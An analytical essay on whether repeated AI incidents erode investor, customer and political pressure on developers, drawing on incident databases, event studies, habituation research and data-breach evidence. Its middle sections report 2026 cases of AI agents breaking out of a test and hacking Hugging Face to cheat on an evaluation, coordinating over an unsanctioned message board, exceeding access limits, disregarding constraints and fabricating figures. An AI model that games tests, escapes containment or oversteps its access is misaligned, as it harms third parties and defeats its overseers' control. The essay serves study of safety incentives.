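# Will repeated AI failures erode market and public pressure for safety?

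## How an AI failure can push a developer towards safety

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. For example, a chatbot's false answer might cost someone money, a driving system might hit a pedestrian, or a software agent might break into a stranger's server. An AI hazard is a near miss, where harm could have followed but did not. When an incident becomes public, the company that built the system may lose customers, market value, political goodwill or a lawsuit. The prospect of these losses gives it a reason to spend money on safety beforehand. This incident-driven incentive works even where no law specifies what the company must build.

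The losses that push a developer towards safety after a failure come from other people's reactions, so the push may weaken as failures repeat, because people may react less to the fiftieth than to the first. Whether AI developers are heading that way depends first on how often their systems fail, which is harder to establish than the published counts suggest.

### Who counts incidents, and how

Two public collections supply most of the numbers. The older is the AI Incident Database. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes it as modelled partly on aviation's accident records, so that engineers and product managers can look up what has already gone wrong with systems like theirs. Human editors review each submission. Their handbook, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident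 as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. To decide whether the system played a part, editors usually ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They record public allegations and do not judge whether they are true. Near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't count. The editors file all the articles about one event under one number.

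The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the second collection. It classifies actual harm as an incident and plausible future harm as a hazard, a distinction set out in the OECD's *Name it to tame it*. A near miss therefore counts as a hazard here but as an incident in the first collection. The OECD also uses software to do the work that editors do for the first collection. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, classify each article the same way, and merge events with similar summaries.

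Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gives 362 AI incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024, based on the AI Incident Database. The 2023 figure was 149, which Williams and Scurrell (2026) cite from the previous edition in *The Watchtower Imperative*. The annual total therefore rose by about 55% in both 2024 and 2025, after staying under 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor, which collects incidents more broadly, recorded 435 in January 2026 alone, its peak at the time. Its six-month average was 326 a month, close to the database's total for all of 2025.

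Neither series measures how often AI fails. The database's *Initial Collection Methodology* explains that American aviation law requires the industry to report accidents. AI had no such requirement, so the founders collected incidents the press had noticed and called them "public incidents". Stanford HAI adds that the coverage leans towards English-language media and conspicuous cases.

Databases also add some incidents years after they were first reported, which changes the totals for past years. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate cameras to monitor his estranged wife, which a local television station had reported in October 2022. The database's contents are also mixed, and this case has little bearing on whether an AI laboratory tests its models properly. The OECD's category of hazards is even broader. In early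 December 2026 its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which then held about 19,672 records, listed as hazards a speech by the head of MI6, an investor's warning about human extinction, and a $10 million fund that a cryptocurrency exchange had set up to defend against AI-assisted code-breaking.

A worse problem for measuring fatigue is that a count built from news reports depends on journalists' interest as well as on the number of failures. If reporters grew bored of AI failures, the count would drop even as the failures continued, and the drop would look like progress. According to the OECD's own page, incidents have shrunk as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more coverage. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the reports into 14 themes and found that some gained share of coverage, some lost it and others fluctuated. McGregor's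 founding paper offers a partial remedy by treating the number of reports attached to one incident as a rough gauge of interest in it. Reports per incident would measure fading attention better than incidents per year.

The AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders outside China, so their data does not depend on press coverage. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported at least one AI incident. Among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. This is consistent with the same adopters running into trouble more often, but the figures don't measure how serious the incidents were.

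Williams and Scurrell regard the published totals as severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53 set high thresholds for reporting. Underreporting also distorts comparisons between companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew 24 of the cases in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* from public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports a developer publishes alongside a new model, and the other three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had documented more of its incidents, so these figures don't show that its models caused seven-eighths of them.

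### The agent incidents of 2026

Most entries in these collections involve deepfakes, fraud, biased decisions or bad advice. In 2026, however, failures involving agents came to dominate the news about AI safety. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own, with access to tools and sometimes the internet.

On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been running an internal cybersecurity test, and the models attacked Hugging Face to cheat on it. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that no customer data was stolen. Clement Delangue,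 Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. He also asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and to provide $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

By July 29 OpenAI (2026) had named its outside reviewers: the security firm CrowdStrike, METR, and the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26, after two METR staff and one Redwood researcher had spent six days at OpenAI's premises. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently. Roughly 1,200 of them made contact through an unsanctioned message board and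 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI's own technical report, also published on August 26, showed that the company had missed several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On September 4, outside researchers described roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had been writing to outside websites and that it had not told the public (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). It had kept quiet for weeks, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). By September 9, researchers had traced agent activity to 12 more websites (Fortune, 2026).

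On September 16 OpenAI released a voluntary framework for disclosing misbehaviour, together with six cases (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The cases varied a good deal, but none looked as serious as the July breach. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes two of them. In one, which happened 27 times, a model in training left itself notes to disregard its normal constraints. In the other, a model made up earnings figures for a California county.

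Later that month it emerged that OpenAI agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Another agent had gone past the access limits of an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, but the authorities there did not hear about it until September. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. By September 26 it had also notified more than 100 organisations of agent activity that might concern them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI also sends these notices when it cannot tell whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public, so a notice does not necessarily mean an agent hacked the recipient. OpenAI was still conducting its review in early October and expected to notify more organisations.

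On September 26, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*), far more than the six published cases and hundred or so notices. The number is larger because Mills's sources counted every episode in which a model took a step that an outside evaluator would find problematic. These included failed attempts, episodes inside internal tests, and some tests in which the company was deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Most of the episodes had caused no known harm outside the laboratory.

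Small rates then do the rest. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to leave its closed test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, and developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. At 1.5%, about 670,000 runs produce 10,000 attempts. (The 1.5% comes from adversarial tests in which the model could not complete the task any other way, so it is no guide to ordinary use.)

The Hugging Face breach shows how much an incident count can depend on the unit chosen. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, the breach should be one incident, however many articles describe it. An analyst counting agents would get about 700. The OECD's monitor has at least three records that cover it: the one from July 21, a second from July 31, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), and a third from August 23, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing,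 Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). The later two add other companies and an official inquiry, so they are not pure duplicates. But the monitor attaches articles to an event for only four days. According to its documentation, later coverage is likely to end up as a separate event, so a story that stays in the news all summer inflates the count.

### How the cost reaches the developer

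Investors respond fastest. A share price reflects the profits that buyers expect, so it falls if they think an incident will bring fines, cancelled contracts or a delayed product. Managers who hold shares then lose money, and the company raises less from any new shares it sells. Investors in a private company make the same judgement at its next funding round. But harm to third parties lowers the share price only to the extent that investors expect the company to be made to pay for it.

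Customers can respond to an AI failure by leaving, or by staying and demanding stronger protections. A bank that buys access to a model can insist on audits, limits on what agents can access, or the right to cancel after a breach. Someone with a free chatbot account can only leave, and will do so over an incident only if they hear about it and care.

Public opinion affects developers mostly through politics, when officials turn voters' anger into investigations, licensing rules or bans. CTech notes that the Hugging Face breach led lawmakers and researchers to call for tighter oversight, and the OECD's August record mentions an official investigation by Alabama. Mills reports that leading AI executives also called for a slowdown and for stronger federal and international regulation.

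Courts and insurers act more slowly. A person harmed by an AI system can sue, and The Record expected the July breach to raise questions of liability. Damages depend on what the claimant can prove, and very little on whether the story is still in the news. An insurer that covers the loss can then raise the premium, exclude AI from the policy or require particular safeguards.

The wiki episode is the clearest case from 2026 of publicity changing what a developer did. Researchers published on a Friday, and OpenAI admitted the omission the next day and published its disclosure framework eleven days later. Forlini reports that the company had committed to publishing the framework in response to the incident. OpenAI says it has since tightened internet restrictions, separated its research environments and expanded monitoring. TechSpot reports that the company's review of past agent activity covers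 about 50 petabytes of records and costs more than $500,000 a day.

Outsiders cannot tell how much of this came from fear of losses. Engineers who discover that 700 of their agents have attacked another company would be alarmed even if the share price did not fall.

The same episode shows the incentive working against safety. A developer's expected loss is roughly the chance of an incident, times the chance that it becomes public, times the loss if it does. Better safety lowers the chance of an incident, but secrecy lowers the chance of publicity, often for less money. A company that volunteers its failures can also look worse than a rival that does not, as METR's list illustrates. Pressure that depends on publicity therefore rewards safety only to the extent that failures are hard to hide.

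### Putting a price on a reaction

The standard way to measure what investors made of an incident is the event study. A share that falls on the day of bad news may have fallen with everything else, so the researcher first estimates what the share would have done anyway. That estimate uses the share's beta, its usual sensitivity to the market, taken from a stretch of trading before the event. A beta of 1.2 means that when the market moves by 1%, the share tends to move by 1.2%. The abnormal return is what remains:

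abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's average daily drift, which is close enough to zero to ignore over one day.

Suppose a company worth $50 billion discloses an incident on a day when the market falls 1%. With a beta of 1.2, its shares should fall 1.2%, but they fall 3%. The abnormal return is −3% − (−1.2%) = −1.8%, and 1.8% of $50 billion is $900 million. The market's fall accounts for the other $600 million of the day's $1.5 billion loss. Since news can leak early and investors can be slow to react, researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days to get the cumulative abnormal return.

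A single result of this kind proves little. If the share often moves 2% in a day for unrelated reasons, −1.8% could easily be chance, so studies average over dozens or hundreds of events. A result near zero is also ambiguous, because investors may not care about the incident, or they may have expected something like it and lowered the price months ago. The method also needs a publicly traded share. OpenAI had none in July 2026, so an event study can't directly measure what the Hugging Face breach cost OpenAI's owners.

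### The argument that the pressure will fade

The worry about fatigue can be set out as four premises.

1. Public AI incidents will be frequent.
2. Repetition weakens the reactions of investors, customers and voters.
3. Developers' effort on safety depends on those reactions.
4. Nothing else will take their place.

If all four hold, developers will have less and less reason to invest in safety just as their systems fail more often.

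Two years of growth at about 55% and the disclosures of 2026 are fairly good evidence for the first premise, but it is still open to dispute. Mills found people at OpenAI who thought the Hugging Face incident was a one-off caused by an unreleased model and unusual testing, and who expected later disclosures to be milder. Other executives and safety researchers told her they had limited confidence that companies could prevent all such behaviour.

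The second premise is the one that can be tested with evidence from other industries. A weaker reaction might mean that people have become numb, or only that they already expected the news. Even if people have become numb, the incentive to adopt a safeguard that cuts failures across the board shrinks only when reactions fade faster than incidents multiply. Suppose a developer has two public incidents a year that cost it $900 million each, and a safety measure would prevent a tenth of all incidents. The measure would save $180 million a year. If incidents triple to six while the cost of each halves to $450 million, the measure would save $270 million, so the developer has more reason to adopt it even though each reaction is weaker. The incentive shrinks only if the cost per incident falls below $300 million, a third of where it started. Evidence that people care less about each new failure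 is therefore not enough to show that the pressure for safety is eroding.

Misbehaving agents are a nuisance to their owner, which counts against the third premise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to improve their results on a test, and OpenAI cannot learn what the models can do from a test they cheated on. Customers will not pay much for an agent that invents figures. A developer would want to fix such faults even without press coverage. This private motive is weakest where the harm falls on outsiders and the product works well for the paying customer. In those cases, the developer's effort does depend on how others react.

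The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook and perhaps the easiest to change. A legal duty to report incidents applies to the hundredth incident as much as to the first, and a judge can award damages in 2029 for a break-in in 2026 even if the public has forgotten it.

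## Why reactions may weaken: habituation, learning, resignation and crowded attention

The fiftieth AI incident may draw a smaller reaction than the first for several reasons. People may have grown numb. Investors may have expected the incident and marked the developer's shares down months earlier. Customers may be as worried as ever but see no point in leaving. The incident may have happened in the week of an election, or it may have been minor. Any of these would produce the same decline in reactions, but some would leave the developer with as much reason to invest in safety as it had at the start.

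### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response through repetition of the stimulus alone. Davis and Egger, in *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates*, give the example of a cat that turns its head towards a ringing bell. As the bell keeps ringing, the cat turns less often and less far, but if a mouse runs past, it may turn again at the next ring. Its ears and neck still work, since the bell sets off the same electrical activity in the early auditory system as before, and a different stimulus can still bring out the full movement. The modern definition, which *Habituation to pain* takes from *Habituation revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2009), therefore excludes dulled senses and tired muscles, so "fatigue" is, strictly speaking, the wrong word for habituation.

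In 1966 Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer listed nine features of habituation found in a wide range of animals. Rankin and thirteen colleagues, including Thompson, revised the list in 2009 and added a tenth, that some of the effects can last for days or weeks. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) gives a short version of the revised list.

If the public habituates to AI incidents in the way the list describes, reactions should drop steeply over the first few incidents and then level off. They should drop faster when incidents are minor and close together, while very severe incidents may provoke as much reaction the tenth time as the first. Reactions should recover at least partly after a quiet period, but each new run of incidents should weaken them faster than the last. Habituation to one kind of failure should spread to similar kinds. A striking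 failure of a different kind should revive some of the reaction to the old kind, as the mouse did for the bell. Psychologists call this dishabituation, and it also weakens with repetition.

Much of the work behind Thompson and Spencer's list measured reflexes in animals, which are very different from boycotts or share prices, but there is some evidence from people. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants, who judged a misdeed less severely after reading an identical description of it several times. *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical* (Pillai, Fazio and Effron, 2023) describes a test outside the laboratory, in which 607 American adults received text messages with headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, they rated the misdeeds they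 had seen as less unethical than new ones, even though they had grown more convinced that the repeated headlines were true. According to Vanderbilt University (2023), where two of the researchers worked, each further repetition had a smaller effect, which fits the levelling-off in Thompson and Spencer's list.

But both studies repeated the same report of the same deed, whereas the public reads about many different AI failures. In the text-message experiment, participants judged corporate wrongdoing more harshly when the headline was new than when it was repeated, so two weeks of bad news about companies had not made all corporate misconduct seem equally harmless. The bad news may still have softened both sets of ratings a little, and comparing them cannot detect that.

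Research on computer security warnings comes closer to the case of AI incidents, because users see many warnings that resemble one another. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed users for three weeks and found that they heeded the warnings less and less. Warnings whose appearance kept changing lost much less of their effect. *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues) used brain scans and eye tracking, and found that attention dropped sharply over a working week but recovered partly between days. Experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) found that people who had got used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings, and this may happen even when they can tell the two apart. By analogy, someone used to skimming stories about silly chatbot errors may also skim one about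 a break-in.

Davis and Egger also warn that the drop in response during a series of stimuli can be a misleading measure of habituation. The drop is steepest when the stimuli are weak and come in quick succession. But when experimenters later tested all the animals with the same stimulus, those previously exposed to strong stimuli, or to long intervals between stimuli, had lost more of their response. A steep decline in reactions during a rapid series of minor AI incidents is therefore poor evidence about how people would react to a serious one.

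### Learning

Investors can react less to each new incident without becoming numb. They may know more about the company each time, and so learn less from another incident.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose a developer's incidents follow a Poisson process, the standard description of events that occur independently at a steady average rate. Investors do not know the rate. They start with a range of beliefs about it that follows a gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers with two parameters, a and b. The convenient way to read the parameters is that investors begin as if they had already watched the company for b years and counted a incidents, so their first estimate of the rate is a/b. After n real incidents in t years, the estimate becomes

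expected rate = (a + n) / (b + t)

One more incident adds 1 to the top of the fraction and so raises the estimate by 1/(b + t). Let each future incident cost the company c, and let investors discount future money at a rate r per year. An extra incident every year for ever then costs c/r in today's money. Adding the direct cost d of the incident that has just happened gives the fall in the company's value:

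loss = d + (c/r) / (b + t)

If b = 2 years, d = c = $10 million and r = 10%, then c/r is $100 million. A first incident right at the start costs the company 10 + 100/2 = $60 million. After three years an incident costs $30 million, and after eight years it costs 10 + 100/10 = $20 million. The reaction has shrunk by two-thirds even though nobody cares less about incidents than before, and it keeps falling towards the direct cost of $10 million. A similar decline in share-price reactions to data breaches would therefore not prove that investors had stopped caring.

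The formula for the loss contains neither a nor n, so the reaction shrinks at the same speed for a careful company and a careless one. The two differ in the standing penalty, the amount by which expected future incidents lower the company's value. If a = 2, investors start by expecting one incident a year and value the company at $100 million less than if they expected none. After eight incidents in eight years, the estimate is still one a year and the penalty is still $100 million. After 24 incidents in the same period, the estimate is 26/10 = 2.6 a year and the penalty is $260 million. Either company loses $20 million on the day of its next incident, so someone who looked only at those one-day losses would wrongly conclude that investors had come to care less about incidents at both.

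How much this weakens the incentive depends on how long someone plans to hold the company's shares. A safeguard that permanently prevents one incident every ten years saves $1 million a year on average. At a 10% discount rate, those savings are worth $10 million to an owner who never sells, whether the company installs the safeguard in the first year or the eighth. For a manager who will soon sell her shares, avoiding one incident before the sale protects $60 million of the company's value at the start, but only $20 million eight years later. By then, investors have largely made up their minds.

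The economist Bengt Holmström modeled this second case in *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). In his model, a manager's output each year is the sum of her ability, her effort and luck. Employers see only the total, and next year they pay her what they expect her to produce. She therefore works harder than her current pay alone would justify, to look able. Employers know she is doing this and allow for it, but she has to keep doing it because they would take lower output as a sign of low ability.

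Her incentive depends on how much weight employers give to the latest result. Suppose they start out as uncertain about her ability as they are about a year's luck (in technical terms, the two have the same variance). They then give the first year's result a weight of one half. By the tenth year they have nine earlier results to go on, and the weight is one eleventh. As the weight approaches zero, so does her extra effort. But if her ability also changes each year by a random amount with half that variance, employers lose as much information about it each year as they gain from the new result. The weight then stays at one half, and the incentive lasts. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some mathematical errors in the original and found that the results hold qualitatively.

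Applied to AI, ability is the quality of a developer's safety work, and effort is the care it takes this year. Reputation then gives the developer a reason to take care while outsiders are still unsure of that quality, or as long as the quality keeps changing.

AI developers replace their models often, which might keep investors learning indefinitely. In the incident example, suppose that half of the old evidence loses its value each year as new models arrive, while the company's underlying incident rate drifts up or down from its previous level. Investors then never have more than the equivalent of two years' evidence, and each incident costs $60 million whether it happens in the first year or the eighth.

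But new models can also shorten the period over which an incident matters. Suppose each model has its own failure rate, unrelated to the last one's, and the company retires it after a year. An incident just after launch raises the expected rate by half an incident a year, but only for that year. That adds about $5 million to the direct cost of $10 million. The total reaction is $15 million, compared with $20 million for a company whose products never change.

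A stream of new models keeps reactions strong only if a failure reveals something lasting about the developer. The events of 2026 give mixed evidence on whether failures do this. If the Hugging Face breach was a one-off, as some people at OpenAI thought, it doesn't help much in predicting how the next model will behave. But the missed warning signs and the silence about the German wiki concern how OpenAI works, and an investor would expect such habits to outlast any one model unless OpenAI changed them.

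### Resignation, crowded attention and a changing mix

People who are resigned are still concerned but believe that nothing they do will help. Privacy researchers have looked for resignation in surveys of internet users. Suppose a customer estimates the yearly chance of a serious privacy failure at 5% with her current chatbot and 1% with a rival. She may well think the difference is worth the trouble of switching. Then the rival has failures of its own, and she raises her estimate for it to 5% too. She is now more worried about chatbots in general, but she stays with her current one because she no longer expects switching to reduce her risk.

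When customers are resigned, developers lose fewer of them after an incident. That could reverse quickly, because the same customers might leave the week a convincingly safer product appeared. They might also vote for a candidate who promised to regulate the whole industry, since a law can fix a problem that switching products cannot. Resigned customers therefore exert little market pressure but may still exert political pressure, whereas people who have habituated exert neither.

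Crowded attention can also weaken reactions, but this effect does not depend directly on how many incidents came before. Newspapers have limited front-page space and legislative committees have limited time, so the reaction to an incident depends partly on what else is happening. The hundredth AI failure could get heavy coverage in a slow news week even if the third went almost unnoticed because it happened during a war.

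AI incidents also compete with one another for attention. When OpenAI released six cases together in September 2026, a newspaper that might have given each of them a story could cover all six in one. An investor who was learning in the way described above would revise his estimate about as much for six cases on one day as for six spread over six weeks, but a reader with ten minutes for the news would react less to the single batch. A developer could therefore disclose everything honestly and completely and still weaken the public reaction by releasing it all on a busy news day.

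The average market reaction to an incident may shrink only because more of the incidents are minor. Suppose that ten serious incidents in a year each take 2% off a developer's share price. The next year brings ten more such incidents, plus forty minor ones that cost 0.1% each. The average fall per incident drops from 2% to 0.48%, even though investors react to each kind of incident as they would have the year before. The sum of the falls rises from 20 to 24 percentage points.

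Better reporting is likely to raise the share of minor incidents on record, and reporting on AI agents improved greatly in the autumn of 2026. Some of OpenAI's notices concerned agents that may have read only public information. A researcher who averaged the responses to all recorded incidents would find that reactions had weakened, but only because disclosure had improved. Avoiding this error means comparing incidents of similar severity, which requires someone to grade them. More reports of minor incidents could still cause real numbness later, because habituation is fastest with weak, frequent stimuli and spreads to similar ones.

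### Near misses and drift inside the company

Staff at an AI developer can also stop reacting to problems. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-ring seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights. Engineers knew about the erosion, and NASA accepted it because nothing had yet gone wrong, as *Out of this world* (2025) recounts. *Adverse Moral Selection* (2026) describes the same drift in hospitals, where staff seriously depart from medical standards for years, rarely out of malice and typically under pressure to perform, until they no longer see this as wrong.

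Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied the idea to AI products in 2025. Companies let language models take consequential actions even though the models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker is involved. Most of the time nothing bad happens, so companies relax their checks or drop human oversight. Rehberger writes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*). He thinks competition makes this worse, because companies in a hurry let temporary shortcuts become the new baseline. Willison, a software developer, had a related worry about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. He wondered whether anyone would care about it before it caused conspicuous economic harm.

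Normalisation of deviance occurs when engineers relax because no disaster has happened, whereas public fatigue supposedly sets in because disasters keep happening. A serious accident should make engineers more careful, but how much more careful depends partly on how strongly outsiders react. If those reactions weaken, companies lose one of the main checks on normalisation of deviance. OpenAI's failure to act on warning signs before the July breach may be an example of this process, or it may have been ordinary oversight, since engineers can misread a warning they have never seen before.

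Experiments show how near misses contribute to this drift. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure, or a near miss that only luck had kept from failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and quite differently from the one who failed. In further studies, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not.

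*Interpreting Near Misses* (Sandman, 2014) argues that becoming less worried after near misses can be sensible learning. A safety professional who already knows how often a certain lapse ends in an accident will treat every near miss as a warning. Most people do not know that rate, so for them each harmless lapse is evidence that such lapses are not very dangerous. Suppose a team starts out believing that one in ten escapes from a test environment will do harm, with as much confidence as if it had seen ten cases. After ninety more escapes without harm, its estimate should be one in a hundred. This is a sound estimate of the risk per escape, but the team also has to count the escapes. If they have become ten times as frequent, the expected amount of harm is unchanged.

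Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this kind of updating did not explain their results. Their participants felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. This is the best evidence here that people can relax for a reason other than learning, and some of it comes from professionals whose work involves risk.

How people describe a near miss affects how cautious they are afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, tested decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect. In Sandman's summary of the research,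 however, the more alarming description only cancels the false reassurance, leaving people about as likely to take precautions as if they had heard of no near miss at all. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders stressed safety over other goals such as efficiency, and when they emphasised a project's significance.

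The same effect can reach the public. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* (2026) summarises research on the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, which found that residents who had come through without much damage tended to expect little harm from the aftershocks. Most people were in a similar position during the AI incidents of 2026. They read that agents had broken out of a test and attacked a company, but they were not harmed themselves. If they worry less the next time, it may be because they took a partly lucky outcome as evidence of low risk, not because they grew tired of the subject.

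### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about a few things that researchers can observe.

| Explanation | A new kind of failure | A familiar failure after a quiet spell | Concern people state when asked | Standing risk penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Strong reaction, and familiar failures matter more again for a while | Larger reaction than before the pause | Falls | Falls |
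| Learning | Strong reaction if the failure was unexpected | Slightly smaller reaction | Follows the expected harm | Stays, or rises as incidents mount |
| Resignation | Little action unless there is an alternative | Little action | Stays high | Falls, as fewer customers leave |
| Crowded attention | Depends on the other news | Larger reaction if the news is quiet too | High when a survey asks, otherwise seldom mentioned | Adjusts late |
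| Changing mix | Unchanged for a given severity | Unchanged for a given severity | Unchanged | Unchanged by the extra minor reports |

People may react less to chatbot errors because they have grown numb to them or because they have already learned what the errors can teach them. A strong reaction to a new kind of failure, such as an agent breaking into servers, does little to distinguish these explanations, since both predict it. The reaction to the next ordinary chatbot error, a week or two later, is more informative. If people have habituated, the break-in should have revived their reaction to ordinary errors. Learning predicts no such revival, unless the break-in also changed their view of how much harm chatbots do.

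Habituation and learning predict opposite effects from a pause in incidents. If people have become habituated, their sensitivity recovers during the pause and they react more strongly to the next incident. If investors are learning, they treat the pause as further evidence about the company and react slightly less. In the example above, the loss would fall from $20 million after eight years to about $18 million after ten. No event study could detect so small a difference at one company, but a clear rise in reactions after a pause would be evidence against learning alone. It would not rule out learning, because investors may be responding to new information, such as a change in the company's models or managers during the pause.

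Surveys can help to separate habituation from resignation if they ask people both how concerned they are and whether they think they can do anything about it. Habituated people should report less concern than before, while resigned people should report as much concern but less belief that they can do anything. Surveys also need to measure salience, the weight an issue carries when nobody has brought it up. Almost anyone will express concern about AI safety to an interviewer who has just mentioned it, so an open question about the country's most important problems gives a better idea of whether attention has moved elsewhere.

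For investors, it is most useful to compare the reaction on the day with the standing penalty. In the example of the company with one incident a year, learning alone cut the loss per incident from $60 million to $20 million, while the standing penalty stayed at $100 million. Suppose instead that investors had learned nothing in those eight years, but customers and officials had grown numb to incidents, which cut the cost of each one to a third. The loss on the day would again be $20 million, but the standing penalty would be only $33 million. An event study would measure the same loss in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to compare the company's overall valuation, borrowing costs or insurance premiums with those of similar companies that have had fewer incidents. Such companies are hard to find, because the developers with the most incidents also tend to have the most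 users and the most ambitious products.

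## Investors and repeated data breaches

Data breaches give researchers a long record of how investors react to repeated failures of the same kind. Listed companies have been announcing breaches since the 1990s, some of them several times, and event studies cover every period since. The typical loss is small, between about 0.3% and 2% of a company's value within a few days. There is only weak evidence that losses have shrunk in general, but somewhat better evidence that investors react less to a company's later breaches than to its first.

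### Event studies since the 1990s

Early studies differ on how much market value companies lost after a data breach. *Is Ransomware an Economically Distinct Attack Type?*, by Gurjar, Manatova and colleagues, lists several of them. In one study of 66 breaches from 1998 to 2000, companies lost about 2.1% on average over two days. In another, of 43 breaches from 1995 to 2000, the average loss was about 1.9%, which was not statistically significant and could easily have been due to chance, but the loss was about 5.4% when the breach involved confidential data. A third study, of only 19 breaches, found no loss.

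Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2011) compared breaches before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and found that the later ones cost companies significantly less. They thought investors had lowered their estimate of the cost after reading about more and more breaches that did not devastate the company. Companies might have become better at recovering, or customers less inclined to leave. Kannan, Rees and Sridhar (2007), in *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements*, found no significant loss overall, but larger losses in the dot-com era than after it.

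Both comparisons are between the years of the internet bubble and the years that followed. A security failure threatens the whole business of an online-only shop, and Gurjar and colleagues note that early research found the largest losses among online companies. If later samples contained fewer such companies, the average loss would have fallen even if investors' thinking had not changed.

In *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006) studied 79 breaches between 2000 and early 2006 and asked whether "privacy fatigue" was setting in. On average, shares fell 0.41% relative to their expected returns on the day of the announcement and 0.58% by the end of the next day, but the loss was gone a week later. Shares in ChoicePoint, a data broker that had let criminals see more than 163,000 credit reports, dropped from $46.01 to $37.64 within weeks but were back at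 their old level a year later. Acquisti and colleagues found no sign that reactions were changing over time, but 64 of their 79 breaches dated from January 2005 or later, so they had little more than a year in which to see a trend.

*The Effect of Data Breaches on Shareholder Wealth* (Gatzlaff and McCullough, 2010) examined 77 breaches from 2004 to 2006, much the same period, and found that the market reaction was stronger in the most recent part of the sample. American companies were then starting to disclose breaches in large numbers, so one would expect any numbness among investors to appear in those years. Kamiya and others (2021) later found an average abnormal return of −0.768%, according to *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues). That loss is no smaller than the losses of 2006.

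Charoen and Khern-am-nuai (2024) make the most direct claim that investors' reactions to breaches have weakened. In *Revisiting the (disappearing) cost of data breach disclosures*, they examined breaches at S&P 500 companies from 2013 to 2021 and found a significantly weaker reaction than earlier research had reported. They attribute this to a shift in how consumers see breaches, and conclude that market forces may not deter companies enough without new regulation.

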